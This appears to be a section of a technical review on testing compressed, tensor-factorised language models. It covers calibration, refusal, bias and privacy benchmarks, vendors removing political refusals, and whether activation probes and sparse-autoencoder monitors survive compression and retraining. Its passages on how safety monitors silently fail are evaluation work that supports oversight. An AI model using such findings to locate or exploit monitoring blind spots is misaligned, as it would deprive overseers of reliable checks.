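A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts n answers into M bins by confidence and computes

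ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence.

Suppose the original and the factorised model each get 750 of 1,000 questions right, but the original has 76% confidence in every answer and the factorised model has 90%. Each model's answers all fall into one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 1 percentage point for the original and 15 for the factorised model. Someone relying on these confidence levels would expect 240 errors from the original and 100 from the factorised model, but each makes 250.

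A model's average confidence can match its overall accuracy even when it is poorly calibrated. For example, a model might give half its answers with 60% confidence and get 90% of them right, then give the other half with 90% confidence and get 60% right. Its average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, but its ECE would be 30 points. ECE can also mislead, because a model with 75% confidence in every answer and 75% accuracy has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, which penalises such a model. It also uses the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

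Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE). With 1,000 questions in ten equal bins and accuracy near 75%, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 3 points. A comparison between two models should use the same questions and the same bins.

In compression research, "calibration" usually refers to the sample text used to fit a compressed model, so a "calibration-aware" compression method may never have involved measuring the model's confidence. *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (2026) gives 128 samples from WikiText-2 as an example of such text, and Beatini and colleagues use the word in the same sense.

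### Which confidence to measure

The simplest measure of confidence is token probability. *FIRST* (2024) has the model answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter and uses the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. For longer answers, an evaluator can take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that length alone doesn't lower the result.

A second measure is agreement between samples, which also works when a provider hides the probabilities. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) describes drawing several random answers from a model and counting how many match the answer it gives without random sampling. Agreement can be high even when the answers are wrong, because a model may repeat the same mistake every time. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains models to match their confidence to this kind of agreement, and its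 main theorem bounds the resulting error only in terms of the gap between agreement and the true chance of being correct.

An evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, an approach covered in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024). Compression could affect these three kinds of confidence differently, so the test should use the kind the application depends on.

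### How confidence can change while the answers stay the same

A model's top answer is the option with the highest score, and its confidence depends on how far ahead that option is. Suppose a model gives option A odds of 3 to 1 over option B, so its confidence in A is 75%. If truncation errors double the difference between the two scores, the answer is still A, but the odds become 9 to 1 and the confidence rises to 90%. If they halve the difference, the answer is again A, but the confidence falls to 63%.

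Dividing all the scores by a constant, fitted on separate questions, corrects a uniform change in confidence without changing any top answer. An uneven change, such as confidence rising on law questions and falling on medical ones, needs more than one constant. Evaluators should therefore report calibration before and after correction.

Retraining can change confidence as well. Distillation from the original model moves the compressed model's probabilities back towards the original's, at least on text like the training data. Stated confidence may shift separately, because a model retrained on confidently worded examples can learn to word its answers the same way. Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a range of accuracies within which a model can in theory become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy.

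### What evidence exists on calibration

Nobody appears to have published the calibration error of a tensor-factorised language model. Zagitov and colleagues report perplexity, accuracy and internal activations. Tomut and colleagues report accuracy, and Fovet and colleagues report similarity to reference answers and energy use. Perplexity penalises confident mistakes, but it combines calibration with predictive ability in one number.

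The closest study of confidence, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026), covers quantisation and pruning. It tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 11 compression methods. One of the tests was PopQA, a set of factual questions grouped by how well known the subject is. With mild compression, such as 4-bit quantisation, 22% to 35% of previously correct answers became wrong. The compressed models' median confidence in these newly wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6.

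That confidence is high for a test on which the original Llama 3.1 8B gets only 26% of the questions right. But it doesn't prove miscalibration, since a well-calibrated model is wrong on half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence. Wu and colleagues had already corrected the confidence scores using a fifth of the questions, so uncorrected scores could be further off. Whether or not the model is miscalibrated, a company that checked only answers with confidence below 0.4 would typically miss at least half of the new errors.

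Rai and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of uncompressed Llama-2 models to recognise paraphrased questions. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions were almost equally accurate, at 89.0% and 89.1%, but calibration differed substantially across the three sizes and did not consistently improve or worsen with size.

The sizes of these effects may not carry over to tensor networks. Quantisation changes every weight slightly, while truncation removes whole patterns from a matrix. Ordinary SVD truncation is closer to tensor-network compression, because a two-core tensor train is an SVD of the reshaped matrix, but the reshaping changes which patterns are lost. Commercial factorised models also go through more retraining than the models in these studies. The general warning still applies, because equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal calibration under any compression method.

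### Measures that improve as the model gets worse

Perplexity can be a misleading measure of tensor compression, most clearly for GPT-OSS-20B. As Zagitov and colleagues compressed more of the model's layers, its perplexity fell on both WikiText-2 and C4, which are plain text rather than the chat format OpenAI built it for. They suggest that compression made the model's badly calibrated predictions more generic.

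Compression can lower perplexity just by making a model less confident. Suppose a model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.9 half of the time and 0.00001 the other half. Its perplexity is 333. If compression changes these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.001, perplexity falls to 45. The model's first choice is right no more often than before, but the model is less confident both when it is right and when it is wrong.

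Divergence from the original would have exposed the change. Testing the model on conversations in its own format would help too.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead in the same way. Wu and colleagues found that ECE tended to improve under compression, with the largest improvements in models that had collapsed. A model with 2% accuracy and 2% confidence has an ECE of zero, so evaluators should always report ECE together with accuracy.

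Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, studied how low-rank factorisation affects privacy, robustness, ethics and fairness. They measured robustness as the drop in accuracy when an attacker rewords the input, and found that compression often made the drop smaller. But a model that is less accurate on the original inputs has less accuracy to lose, so the accuracy on reworded inputs matters more than the drop.

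### Refusals and private information

Refusal tests have to measure two opposite errors, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe and useless. In the May 2026 card for HyperNova 60B, which FriendliAI reproduces, Multiverse Computing describes two refusal tests and two bias tests:

| Test | Size | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 forbidden prompts | How often the model gives harmful help |
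| XSTest | 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts | Refusal rate, which should be low on safe prompts and high on unsafe ones |
| BBQ | 58,492 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy on questions that invite stereotypes |
| StereoSet | 2,115 examples | Preference for stereotyped sentences, ideally 50% |

The card's text gives no scores on these tests for HyperNova or the original GPT-OSS-120B, so it provides no evidence that the compressed model refuses as reliably as the original or is as fair. An earlier version of the card, from Multiverse Computing, doesn't mention the four tests.

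The company ran each test once. If a model gave harmful help on 5% of the StrongREJECT prompts, the standard error would be 1.2 percentage points, so a small difference from the original model's score could be due to chance. The card also doesn't state whether the prompts included jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards. XSTest may not separate good models, because the *XSTest* page from AIMS, a Stanford lab, marks the test as saturated. Comparing the two models' results on each prompt would be more informative than comparing their totals.

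The nearest evidence from factorised models concerns private information. Asante and colleagues compressed LLaMA-2 13B to half its size with three low-rank methods, then placed personal details such as phone numbers in a conversation and asked the model for them. All the compressed models revealed more than the original, whether the prompt contained no examples or examples of refusing. When the examples showed a model revealing the details, the compressed models revealed slightly less than the original. Asante and colleagues attribute this to weaker instruction-following, which also makes a model worse at copying bad examples.

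These results are limited evidence about chatbots because the compressed LLaMA-2 model was the base version, which Meta had not trained to act as an assistant. It therefore had few refusals to lose. Repeating the experiment on the chat version would be a better test. The compressed models also reproduced fewer email addresses from a collection of real company emails often used for training. That improves privacy, but it could be a side effect of the models retaining less information in general.

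### Bias and truthfulness

An average bias score can stay the same while the treatment of particular groups changes. Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations to a gender. After 3-bit quantisation with one method, Llama's preference for the stereotyped answer rose by about 6 percentage points on male examples and fell by about 4 on female ones, so the overall change was near zero. In another setting, preference for the stereotype fell by 53 points for the word "secretary", compared with 2 points overall. The 53-point estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 14 to 78 points. Picking the most extreme of many groups also exaggerates the effect, so an evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the results.

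The comparison of compression methods by von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, shows how far bias and language tests can move while an English knowledge test hardly does. These are some of their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Version | MMLU (English) | Global-MMLU-Lite (several languages) | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.38 | 56.00 | 79.15 |
| 4-bit quantisation (AWQ) | 61.22 | 54.20 | 76.12 |
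| 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 61.36 | 49.33 | 72.91 |
| Half the model removed by depth, then distilled | 60.87 | 42.82 | 44.04 |

The last model lost half a point on MMLU and 35 points on BBQ. The BBQ drop doesn't necessarily mean the model became more prejudiced. Each BBQ question has three options, so guessing would score 33%. Some questions leave out the fact needed to answer, and the correct choice is that the answer is unknown. A model can get these wrong by choosing the stereotyped person or by choosing either person at random. The HyperNova card lists accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between these errors, so an evaluator should also count how often the wrong answers follow the stereotype.

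Asante and colleagues tested fairness by having models predict people's incomes and comparing the predictions by race, sex and age. One low-rank method, BASEL, kept the differences between groups close to those of the original model, while the other two made them noticeably larger. So the choice of method can matter as much as the amount of compression.

Less evidence has been published on truthfulness. The closest result for a CompactifAI model is the small drop in factual correctness in Sopra Steria's test, which could be noise. Von Rad and colleagues divide truthfulness into misinformation, invented facts and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken view. They conclude that preserved performance doesn't indicate preserved safety, fairness or privacy.

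In the PopQA tests, compressed models usually lost a larger share of their correct answers about well-known subjects than about little-known ones. With 5% of its layers removed, Llama lost 38% to 40% of its correct answers about well-known and moderately known subjects, but only 19% of those about obscure ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. A truthfulness test should therefore include common facts, and it should also record whether the model answers "I don't know".

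### Long documents and other languages

Testing with short questions can miss a loss that appears only with long inputs. The May version of HyperNova kept 96% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro but only 82% on AA-LCR, which requires reasoning over long documents. The loss probably predates February's tool-use training, because Multiverse Computing reports AA-LCR scores of 34 before that training and 36 after. An evaluator can test the cause more directly by asking the same question with increasing amounts of irrelevant text around the passage containing the answer. If both models do equally well on the short version and only the compressed one fails on the long version, input length is causing the failure.

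Languages that are missing from the retraining data are at similar risk. The May card for HyperNova describes English as the primary language and other languages as "Not formally evaluated". Compression may or may not have made HyperNova worse in those languages, so a buyer who needs German will have to test it. The table above suggests that the risk exists even without retraining, since GPTQ left the English MMLU score unchanged but lowered the multilingual score by nearly 7 points.

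The best test uses translations of the same questions, because the evaluator can then compare the loss in each language with the loss in English. Refusals also need testing in each language, since a model's responses to English prompts are weak evidence of how it would handle a harmful request in Japanese.

### Removing political refusals on purpose

Some vendors change refusals deliberately. Multiverse Computing did so with Quasar 1.1, its compressed version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and Multiverse Computing reports these refusal rates:

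| Prompts | GLM-5.2 | Quasar 1.0 | Quasar 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive | 71.18% | 63.75% | 41.00% |
| Harmful (JailbreakBench) | not given | 92.00% | 93.00% |

The company states that the restrictions inherited from GLM-5.2 are "gone", but Quasar 1.1 still refuses two in five of the political prompts. The claim that the safety filters are untouched is based on a comparison between two compressed models, and no figure is given for the original. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, so the difference between 92% and 93% is one request.

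Refusal rates also measure only part of the problem the company describes, because it objects to GLM-5.2's "state-aligned framing" of history and politics as well as its refusals. A model that stops refusing can still give one-sided answers. The announcement includes no measurement of one-sidedness and cites no outside test of refusals.

Multiverse Computing made a similar claim in November 2025 for DeepSeek R1 Slim, a compressed version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1. It tested the compressed model on about 25 questions on restricted topics, with GPT-5 as the judge, so each answer moves the result by about 4 percentage points.

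### Did the factorisation or the retraining cause the change?

Quasar shows why the cause of a change in refusals can be hard to identify. According to the company, compression doesn't change inherited refusals, and a separate adjustment made while the model is running removed them in version 1.1. But Quasar 1.0's refusal rate on political prompts was already 7 points lower than GLM-5.2's. The pruning of experts, the retraining or chance could explain that difference. Version 1.1 was also retrained again, so the adjustment may not explain all of the later fall.

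Retraining alone, even on harmless data, can drastically change a model's behaviour. Asante and colleagues fine-tuned an uncompressed LLaMA-2 7B on mathematics, then gave it instructions designed to suppress its ethics and asked it to judge immoral actions. The share it called "not wrong" rose from 10% before the fine-tuning to 92% afterwards. If a vendor had factorised the model before retraining it on the same mathematics, an outside tester could easily have blamed the factorisation for the change.

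Factorisation itself can also do harm. In the same study, low-rank models did up to 40% worse than the original at judging everyday moral situations when given no examples. A few examples recovered part of the loss, so some of the ability was still there but harder to bring out.

The control for retraining applies here as well, so each behavioural test covers the original model, the original after the same retraining, the truncated model and the finished model. The truncated model needs a coherence check first, because if it produces nonsense it will give no harmful help, and an automatic judge may count that as safe behaviour.

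### A minimum set of tests

All versions of the model should run with the same chat format, system prompt and sampling settings. If answers are sampled randomly, a second run of the original model shows how much difference to expect by chance.

| Behaviour | Minimum test | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | At least 1,000 questions from the intended use | Accuracy, ECE and Brier score, before and after correcting confidence |
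| Refusals | Harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and safe requests that sound harmful | Both error rates, and every prompt on which the models differ |
| Private information | Requests for personal details given earlier in the conversation | Leaks with no examples, with examples of refusing and with examples of leaking |
| Bias | BBQ, with and without the fact needed to answer | Accuracy and share of stereotyped errors, for groups chosen in advance |
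| Truthfulness | Facts about well-known and obscure subjects, and questions with false premises | New errors, confidence in them, and how often the model admits ignorance |
| Long documents | The same questions at several input lengths | Loss at each length relative to the shortest |
| Languages | Translated questions and harmful requests in every language users need | Loss in each language relative to English |

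## Testing whether the internal computation is preserved

People who study or monitor a model's activations usually work on the original model. Their findings apply to a factorised version only if it still reaches its answers in much the same way, which equal answers don't guarantee. "The same computation" can mean any of three conditions, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Condition | Test |
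|---|---|
| Activations at matching points are similar | Run both models on the same text and compare the vectors |
| The same tool finds the same information | Apply a probe or feature dictionary built on the original, without refitting it |
| The same component has the same effect | Alter it in both models and compare how the answers change |

Only the last condition concerns what a model uses to reach its answer. The hypothetical original model adds two numbers to decide whether their sum is even, while model C only checks whether both are odd or both are even. If C stores each number along its own direction, a newly trained probe could still read the total from C, because the probe can do the addition itself. Overwriting the total with one that is larger by 1 flips the original's answer, but C has nothing equivalent to overwrite because none of its later steps use the total.

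Of the studies described below, only the residual-stream measurements concern tensor networks. The others cover pruning, quantisation, distillation or fine-tuning, so they show what can happen inside a changed model but not how often it happens after factorisation.

### Direction and length of the residual stream

To measure drift, an evaluator runs the original and factorised models on the same text and records their residual-stream vectors, x and x̂ respectively, at each token. The angle between x and x̂ measures the change in direction, and the ratio ‖x̂‖/‖x‖ measures the change in length. Zagitov and colleagues took both measurements just after the last compressed block and averaged them over tokens from WikiText-2. The results therefore include the accumulated effect of every compressed block.

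The vectors stayed close to the originals in direction and length in runs with low perplexity, but turned further away, shrank, or both in runs with high perplexity. The table shows four runs from the paper's detailed results, with tensor trains in both attention and feed-forward matrices. The last column combines the angle θ and length ratio ρ into a distance relative to the original vector's length, √(1 + ρ² − 2ρ cos θ). These distances are approximate because they are calculated from average values of θ and ρ.

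| Model | Blocks compressed | Angle before → after repair | Length ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1 | 16.9° → 24.7° | 0.98 → 1.02 | 0.29 → 0.43 |
| GPT-J | 5 | 28.2° → 31.2° | 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 3 | 33.6° → 36.8° | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 6 | 40.4° → 43.8° | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.66 → 0.69 |

Repair can improve a model's scores without returning it to the original's internal state. In all four runs, repair improved perplexity on WikiText-2 but increased the angle on text from the same collection. The vectors in LLaMA 2 regained some of their length but ended up further from the original. The effect also occurred with a Tucker decomposition instead of tensor trains. When attention in five GPT-J blocks was compressed this way, repair raised the angle from 16.6° to 21.6°.

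Repair also weakened the relationship between angle and perplexity. GPT-J with six compressed blocks and no repair had an angle of 30.1° and a C4 perplexity of 36.7, while the repaired five-block version had a similar angle, 31.2°, but a perplexity of 20.3. We also can't use angles to compare damage between models. Before repair, LLaMA 2 with three compressed blocks had a larger angle than GPT-J with five, although its C4 perplexity had risen by 35% and GPT-J's by 158%.

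A mean angle can also hide differences between tokens. An average of 28° could mean that every vector turned by 28°, or that a third turned by 84° and the rest not at all. Reporting the spread as well would distinguish these cases.

This experiment again lacks its most important control, the original model given the same training. Repair may have turned the vectors by adapting the model to Wikipedia's style, in which case the same training would turn the original's vectors too. If repair turned them in a direction unrelated to the truncation damage, the cosines multiply, and repair alone turned the vectors by about 18° in the one-block GPT-J, slightly more than the 16.9° from truncation. Measuring the angle between the original and a retrained original would show how much of the final drift is unrelated to compression.

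### How much a model can rotate without changing

A transformer can rotate its whole residual stream and compute exactly the same function. Suppose a rotation Q turns every vector x into Qx. If we also replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ, its output is

(WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx

because QᵀQ is the identity. The matrices that write to the stream need the matching change, so that their outputs are rotated too. The normalisation in models such as LLaMA 2 depends only on the vector's length, apart from scale factors that we can move into the next matrix. The compression method SliceGPT uses this freedom to choose convenient directions for the stream. Drift alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has a new mechanism.

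The models that Zagitov and colleagues tested have much less freedom. When they compressed blocks 14 to 18 of GPT-J, the nine blocks after them kept their original weights. The repair adapters don't seem to have changed those later blocks either. The adapters took up about 0.1% of the model's storage, which is consistent with rank-16 adapters on five blocks. Adapters on all 28 would need about 0.6%. The later blocks therefore still apply W, not WQᵀ, and a rotated stream gives them different inputs.

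Some changes to the stream have little effect on later blocks. If a later matrix has a small singular value for some direction, drift along that direction barely affects its output. A uniform change in the stream's length also has a limited effect, because each block normalises the stream before processing it. But blocks add their outputs to the unnormalised stream. If the stream has 0.64 times its original length, an unchanged output from a later block is about 1.6 times as large relative to the stream as it was originally.

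The drift's effect on later blocks would be a more informative measure than the raw angle. For each later matrix W, an evaluator would normalise x and x̂ as the model does, multiply both by W and measure the difference between the results. If repair increased the raw angle but reduced this difference, the extra drift would lie mostly in directions that have little effect on later blocks. If both increased, the later blocks would be producing better predictions from inputs less like those in the original model, which would be much stronger evidence that the computation had changed.

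### Comparing the arrangement of activations

Another measure ignores rotation altogether and compares how the activations are arranged relative to each other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes a matrix X with one row per token from the original and a matching matrix Y from the compressed model. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a shift, a rotation and a uniform change of scale. If a model rotated every activation vector by 90° in the same way, the cosine similarity between the original and rotated vectors would be 0, but CKA would still be 1. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) presents this insensitivity as an advantage when comparing quantised or fine-tuned models. It is a drawback for a monitor that reads one fixed direction, because CKA can't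 detect a rotation that breaks the monitor.

Reporting several measures together therefore helps. For models trained in low-rank form, *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares the distance between activations, their cosine similarity and their CKA at every layer. Low cosine similarity with high CKA suggests a rotation, while low values for both mean that the arrangement of the activations has changed. CKA also depends on the evaluation text, so *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) compares only changes in CKA on one dataset.

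High similarity doesn't guarantee that a particular skill survives. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and tested it on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, "Mary and John went to a shop, and John handed a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this skill to 26 attention heads, including the Name Movers, which copy the correct name to the output.

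Removing 30% of all heads left an average cosine similarity of 0.980 (an angle of about 11°, smaller than any in the table above) and a CKA of 0.941. But the Name Movers' direct contribution to the answer fell to 9.2% of its original size, and accuracy on the task fell from 94.8% to 51.4%, close to chance. The similarity scores were averages over all directions and layers, while performance on the task depended on a few heads.

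### Reusing a probe

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. An evaluator records the original model's activations x on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits weights w and an offset b so that the score w·x + b separates the two groups. Applying the same w and b to the factorised model's activations shows whether an existing monitor still works, while fitting a new probe shows whether the information can still be recovered linearly. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the factorised model probably encodes the information differently. *ApexQuant* (2026) reports both tests for quantised models that don't process language.

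A probe can still work after a large drift in activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, one trained on another model's reasoning and one trained for chat. Both successors were substantially retrained but not compressed. In the reasoning models, the cosine between old and new activations ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, equivalent to angles of about 16° to 38°, which is similar to the drift in the tensor-train models.

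The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° across the successors. Even so, the probes' AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts. A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction, w. If the separation between the two groups rotates 30° away from w, 87% of it remains along w, which is often enough to rank the prompts correctly.

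However, AUC can miss a failure because it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) showed this with artificial data. Shifting all the scores by the same amount left AUC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the original threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Moving the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal became weaker relative to the noise.

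Comparing the direction itself in two models also requires a measure of noise. A common estimate of a "refusal direction" is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Even within one model, two estimates from different halves of the prompts don't match exactly. According to Varshney, their expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where n is the number of prompts in each group, d is the length of the activation vector, and ρ is the distance between the group means in units of the spread within each group. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, 89 prompts per group gave an expected cosine of 0.982. The direction's cosine with the original was 0.9999 after 8-bit quantisation, so there was no detectable movement. After 4-bit quantisation it was 0.965, below the 0.980 that two estimates within the 4-bit model reached, so the direction had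 rotated. A vendor's claim that a direction survived "with a cosine of 0.99" means little without the number of prompts.

Retraining may degrade a monitor more than compression does. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes fitted on original models became clearly worse after the models were fine-tuned on refusals, while quantisation alone caused no comparable drop. Varshney cites a study of activation monitors by Evan Duan with the same pattern. Truncating a tensor train usually changes the weights far more than quantisation does, so these results don't show that a monitor still works on a truncated model before retraining. They do mean that testing the monitor on the truncated model is not enough if the vendor then retrains that model.

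### Reusing a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder extends the idea of a probe to thousands of directions at once. It converts an activation x into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the few that are active:

h = f(W_E x + b_E),  x̃ = W_D h + b_D

where f is a simple nonlinear function. Researchers then interpret the features by looking at the text that activates them. To test a compressed model, an evaluator keeps the autoencoder fixed, runs both models on the same tokens and correlates each feature's values in one model with its values in the other.

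Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, compared features before and after quantisation in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A feature counted as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. With 7-bit weights, 18.7% of active features failed, although perplexity improved by 5.6%. With 6-bit weights, 48.7% failed. Most of the features that failed were degraded rather than lost, and none had a correlation below 0.5 at either precision. As a check, the same method was used to compare the unquantised version of a smaller model, Pythia-70M, with itself. The correlation was 1, so the method doesn't create differences of its own.

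The perplexity improvement is less convincing because the unquantised Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in the main test and 46 with longer contexts, both unusually high for such a model. A small improvement on those figures doesn't establish that the quantised model predicted text better. The survival rate also depends on the correlation cutoff. For Pythia-70M with 6-bit weights, it fell from 80% at a cutoff of 0.8 to 44% at 0.95. Correlation also ignores scale, so a feature that fires at half its former strength can still correlate perfectly with the original, even though a monitor with a fixed threshold could miss it.

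How well a fixed autoencoder rebuilds the activations is a much weaker test, because a model that can barely predict text may still produce activations that an old autoencoder can rebuild. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found that autoencoders from the original GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B worked on half-pruned versions about as well as newly trained ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, likewise conclude that existing autoencoders remain usable after pruning half the weights with a method called Wanda. In their test on Gemma 3 1B, the share of variation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, but the same pruning raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020.

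Another test is to train a new autoencoder on the compressed model and look for features that match the original's, but a poor match could come from the autoencoders alone. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, fewer than 4% of features had a close match. They also switched features off one at a time. Features that had survived pruning in nearly the same direction mattered no more to the output than those that hadn't, so this kind of survival doesn't show how much a feature affects the output.

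### Altering a component

Activation patching tests what a component does. For the Mary and John task, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record how far the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John".
2. Run it on an altered sentence in which a third name replaces the second "John".
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one head's output with its output from the altered sentence.
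4. Record how much the lead of "Mary" over "John" changes.

Repeating this for every head in both models shows whether the same heads matter, and by how much.

An attention head's effect on the output can reverse even when its weights stay the same. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons, they left the weights of all 26 heads unchanged, but the Name Movers attended mostly to "John" and their direct contribution to the correct answer changed from +3.58 to −1.10. Accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below chance. The same could happen to the unchanged later blocks of a partly factorised model if their input has changed.

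This example doesn't show that a compressed model can match the original's score while using a different mechanism, because an ordinary accuracy test on the task would have revealed the failure. The cause is also uncertain, since Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to losing the largest neurons but describe a method that removes the smallest ones.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, give better evidence that a nearly normal output can hide internal damage. They used the same task on the Pythia family of models and switched off heads that contributed 0.5 to the correct name's lead over the wrong one. In the 410-million-parameter model, the lead rose by 0.05, because heads that normally suppress the answer became weaker and other components contributed more. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the lead fell by 0.38. Compensation therefore made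 the small model look unharmed, and a test on a small model can't replace one on a large model.

Compression can trigger the same compensation. Gupta and colleagues quantised ten heads of the small model to 4 bits, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' own contribution fell by 1.70, but the final lead fell by only 0.54. Someone using the original's list of important heads to explain the quantised model would overestimate those heads' importance.

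*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) found that DistilGPT-2, which has fewer layers than GPT-2, kept some of GPT-2's circuits and lost others. The proposed explanation is that the lost circuits needed more layers than DistilGPT-2 has. Factorisation keeps every layer, so this limit doesn't apply, although truncation could still damage one step of a circuit.

### An experiment that would decide the question

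Nobody appears to have published activation patching results for a tensor-factorised language model. GPT-J with five compressed blocks would be a good place to start, since its drift is already known and its later blocks are unchanged. The evaluator would have to swap in only parts of the original model's residual stream after the last compressed block. Swapping in the entire stream would not test the compressed blocks, because the later blocks of the unrepaired model would then produce exactly the original's output.

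An evaluator can find the components that the original model uses for a task and then, in both models, copy each component's output from one prompt into a run on another. The evaluator would also copy outputs from the original model into the factorised one, first unchanged and then after a rotation fitted on unrelated text. Inserting random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model.

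| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The original's vectors have their usual effect | The component's output still has the same meaning and direction |
| They have it only after the rotation | The computation is similar, but monitors need realigning |
| They have no such effect, and other components now carry the task | The model uses a different mechanism |
| The original changes in the same way after the same retraining | Retraining alone is enough to explain the change |

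A training experiment could test whether the drift matters. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* describes such an experiment for damaged models, in which retraining penalises activations similar to the teacher's. If a factorised model recovered as well with this penalty as without it, it wouldn't need to return to its original activations to regain its scores. Rewarding similarity instead might produce a repaired model on which old monitors still work.

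### Using old monitors on a compressed model

Information in a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones, so a probe's location determines how much testing it needs. In the GPT-J runs, the blocks before block 14 were unchanged, so a probe in those blocks would give the same scores on the same text. Any probe after the first changed block needs a new test, and so does every probe if the vendor has compressed or retrained the whole model.

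That test should use the original threshold and count missed cases and false alarms, once after truncation and again after retraining. If the monitor fails, the easiest fix is to move the threshold, and the next easiest is to fit a new probe. For a sparse autoencoder, whether the features a monitor uses survive matters more than the average survival rate. A claim that certain heads or layers cause a behaviour needs new patching experiments, because similar activations and a working probe don't confirm it.

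A working monitor also doesn't show that the model still behaves safely. Varshney cites tests by Sahil Kadadekar in which 4-bit quantisation lowered refusal rates by 12 to 68 percentage points while output quality held up, and probes were poor at detecting the damage. A probe may still detect a harmful request in a model that no longer refuses it.

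## Whether the factors have a physical or mechanistic meaning

Factorisation gives a model parts that have no counterpart in the original. For example, a three-core chain for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix might have two bonds with 100 values each. Some proponents argue that these parts make a model easier to understand as well as smaller. If so, a factorised model could be useful even where quantisation compresses better.

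### The claims

Tomut and colleagues argue that pruning and low-rank approximation reduce the effective number of neurons, while tensor networks act on a model's "correlation space". In the first CompactifAI preprint, they write that truncating the bonds keeps the most relevant correlations among a layer's neurons and discards the irrelevant ones. They therefore call the method more "interpretable" and "explainable" than its alternatives. As evidence, they report summarisation scores and timings, but they do not test interpretability.

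Multiverse Computing has since made stronger claims. In an interview on the company's website (Multiverse Computing, 2024), Orús said that reformulating AI in the language of tensor networks would make it "efficient, powerful and explainable". Multiverse Computing's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) claims that the technology can isolate and remove the weights behind a learned behaviour such as censorship, but its benchmark scores and sample answers don't show where the model stored that behaviour.

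Hamreras and colleagues make more specific claims:

- A tensor-train layer is equivalent to a stack of sparse linear layers.
- The bonds carry features from one layer of this stack to the next.
- The entropy across a bond could measure how correlations are organised.

The first claim is a mathematical fact. They have tested the second on small image classifiers, and they leave the third to future research.

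### Correlations in physics and in a weight matrix

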